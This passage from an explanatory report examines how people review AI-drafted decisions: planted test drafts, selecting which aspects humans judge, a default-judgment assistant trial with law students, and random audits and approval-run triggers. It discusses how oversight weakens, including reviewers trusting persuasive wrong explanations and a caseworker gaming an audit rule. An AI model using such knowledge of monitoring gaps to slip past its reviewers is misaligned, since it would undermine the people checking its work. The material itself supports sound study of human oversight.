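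If people instead judge by a handful of remembered cases, the agency would need many more planted drafts. Raising the error rate from 2% to 20% would take 225 for every 1,000 real drafts, which is almost a quarter more reading. The agency would also need a reliable way to stop planted drafts from taking effect. Otherwise, a caseworker who missed one might cut off a real person's benefits.

### Fewer and better-chosen reviews

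Turan's simulation suggested that a reviewer with limited capacity may catch more by reviewing fewer cases, and the fact-checking experiment found that people did best when the AI decided the cases it was confident about. Both approaches selected whole cases, while *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) considers which parts of a case a person should judge.

In their method, an AI scores every part, and a person judges only a few. Under a simple linear model, the value of asking a person about one part is proportional to

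b² × v

Here v measures how much people's judgments vary in ways the AI's scores don't predict, and b measures how strongly that variation affects the final decision. Suppose b is 3 for a claimant's income and 2 for housing costs, but v is 0.2 for income and 1 for housing costs. Then b²v is 1.8 for income and 4 for housing costs, so the caseworker should check housing costs first, although income matters more to the decision.

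Tan and colleagues tested combining AI scores with human judgments on 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference. They divided each review into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity, and tried to predict the average score reviewers had given each paper on a 1-to-10 scale. With one AI model, GPT-5-mini, predictions from the AI's scores alone were off by about 0.70 points on average. Adding human judgments on three aspects reduced the error to 0.475, compared with 0.481 for human judgments on all ten aspects without the AI.

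The method chose the same three aspects for every paper: whether the evidence supported the claims, originality, and significance, so a fixed checklist would have done just as well here. Choosing the aspects with the largest expected disagreement between the AI and people did noticeably worse. Consistent disagreement can be harmless, since an AI that always scores clarity one point too high needs only a simple correction.

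Another AI extracted the human judgments from old reviews, so no reviewer in the study judged only three aspects. Those reviews also contained the scores that the method had to predict. When Tan and colleagues used one reviewer's judgments to predict the other reviewers' scores, three aspects still closed about 89% to 95% of the gap between using the AI's scores alone and combining them with all ten human judgments. But the target was still the reviewers' scores, which may not reflect the right decision. Time savings are also uncertain, since someone has to read most of a paper to judge any part of it properly. The higher rejection rate for coding agents' plans than for single prompts is a further hint that what people are shown matters, but it is not a test of this method.

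The main objection is that selecting which aspects people judge can permanently hide rare problems. Fewer than 4% of the old reviews discussed ethics, so the method never selected ethics for a person to judge. Tan and colleagues recommend always having people judge such aspects. Doing so added one question per paper and barely changed the accuracy of the predictions. At the agency, a rule might never select a claimant's disability for human review because it affects few decisions, although overlooking it could be disastrous for the claimant.

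Tan and colleagues also recommend full human review of a random sample of cases, but they didn't test it. Suppose that each week the agency sends its 200 most doubtful drafts to the caseworker, and 10 wrong ones remain among the other 800. A random audit of 50 of those 800 has about a 52% chance of including none of the wrong ones, so one clean audit means very little. Over 12 weeks, the audits would cover 600 drafts and include about 7 or 8 wrong ones, enough for the agency to notice a problem if auditors catch most of them. Such audits correct few errors, but they can show that the selection rule is missing a type of error.

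### AI that shows reviewers where to look

An AI can also point reviewers to the evidence they need. The most detailed test of this involved default judgments, which courts issue against people who did not respond to a claim. Defendants respond in 6% of debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. When they don't respond, court staff are the main protection against a faulty claim.

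The court's staff review as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment a year. Its research attorneys spend an average of about four minutes on each, although a case file averages 55 pages. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* reports an audit of 188 cases in which the court had ruled for a company that had bought the debt. A major defect should have prevented the judgment altogether in 4% of the cases, the amount should have been lower in 10%, and the company should have had to correct errors before judgment in 32%.

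The researchers built an assistant that checks seven legal requirements. For each part of a requirement, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and shows quotations or tables from the file. They recruited 66 law students, trained them for 80 minutes and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case.

The published rates allow a count of the errors behind them, for 204 case reviews in each group:

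| Requirement | Defects present | Caught without AI | Caught with AI | Wrongly rejected without AI | Wrongly rejected with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit for suing | 32 | 29 | 31 | 42 | 23 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 13 | 12 | 25 | 9 |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 18 | 11 | 17 | 13 | 18 |
| Balance of the debt | 14 | 11 | 12 | 26 | 9 |
| Record of who owned the debt | 6 | 3 | 3 | 22 | 11 |
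| The two other requirements | 0 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 7 |
| Total | 89 | 67 | 75 | 145 | 77 |

Students without the assistant missed 22 defects, and those with it missed 14. Most of that improvement came from one requirement, that the amount requested match the complaint. For the others, the two groups differed by no more than two defects, so the evidence that the assistant improves detection is fairly weak. Wrongful rejections fell much more, from 145 to 77, which accounts for most of the gain in accuracy. Students with the assistant also worked about 26% faster.

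When the ten minutes ran out, the experiment's website by default recorded any unfinished requirement as satisfied. A defect therefore counted as missed whether a student had examined it and judged it harmless or had run out of time before reaching it. Since students without the assistant were slower, this rule could explain some of their extra misses, but not their extra wrongful rejections, because it turned unfinished items into approvals.

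The effect was probably limited, since students without the assistant averaged about 49 seconds per requirement, or just under six minutes for all seven. In the court, where staff average four minutes per case, the same rule could hide many more unfinished checks. Recording these as "not checked" would at least let a supervisor distinguish them from real approvals.

Students using the assistant caught most of its mistakes but accepted some that students without it would have avoided. The quotations may have helped, because a reader can compare a date with the original document in seconds. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments in which explanations reduced reliance on wrong advice only when checking them took less effort than doing the task. A persuasive explanation that is hard to check can be worse than no explanation. In the skin experiment by Xu and colleagues, wrong advice lowered the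 public's accuracy by about 15 percentage points when it was only a prediction, and by 21 points when a language model explained it.

Quotations may be less useful when something is missing from the file, or when the AI quotes the right passage but misreads the law. The record of who owned the debt takes more reasoning to check than most of the other requirements, and students caught 3 of its 6 defects with or without the assistant. But the assistant halved their wrongful rejections on that requirement.

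The students were also new to the work, had more time than court staff and followed a checklist that the court doesn't normally use. They rejected far more requests than the court does. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court rejected none on these requirements, although 6 had defects that should have prevented judgment. The assistant could therefore help busy staff more than it helped the students. Staff could also come to rely on it too heavily after months of use. The researchers plan a year-long study at the court, which should give better evidence on both possibilities.

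### Rotation and audits of long approval runs

A limited search found no trial of two other remedies proposed for AI review. One is to rotate reviewers before their attention falls. The benefit may be limited, because the coding testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Rotation might also take people off a task just as they have learned what its errors look like.

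The other proposal is to audit a reviewer's work after a long run of approvals. Suppose the agency triggers an audit after 150 approvals in a row, and reviewers reject only drafts that are wrong. If 2% of drafts are wrong, a caseworker who catches 70% of errors has about a 12% chance of approving the next 150. The chance is about 41% for one who catches 30%, and 100% for one who never looks. The trigger would pick out careless reviewers more often than careful ones. But a caseworker who knew the rule could easily evade it by rejecting a good draft every hundred or so, and the claimant would have to wait for someone to correct the rejection.
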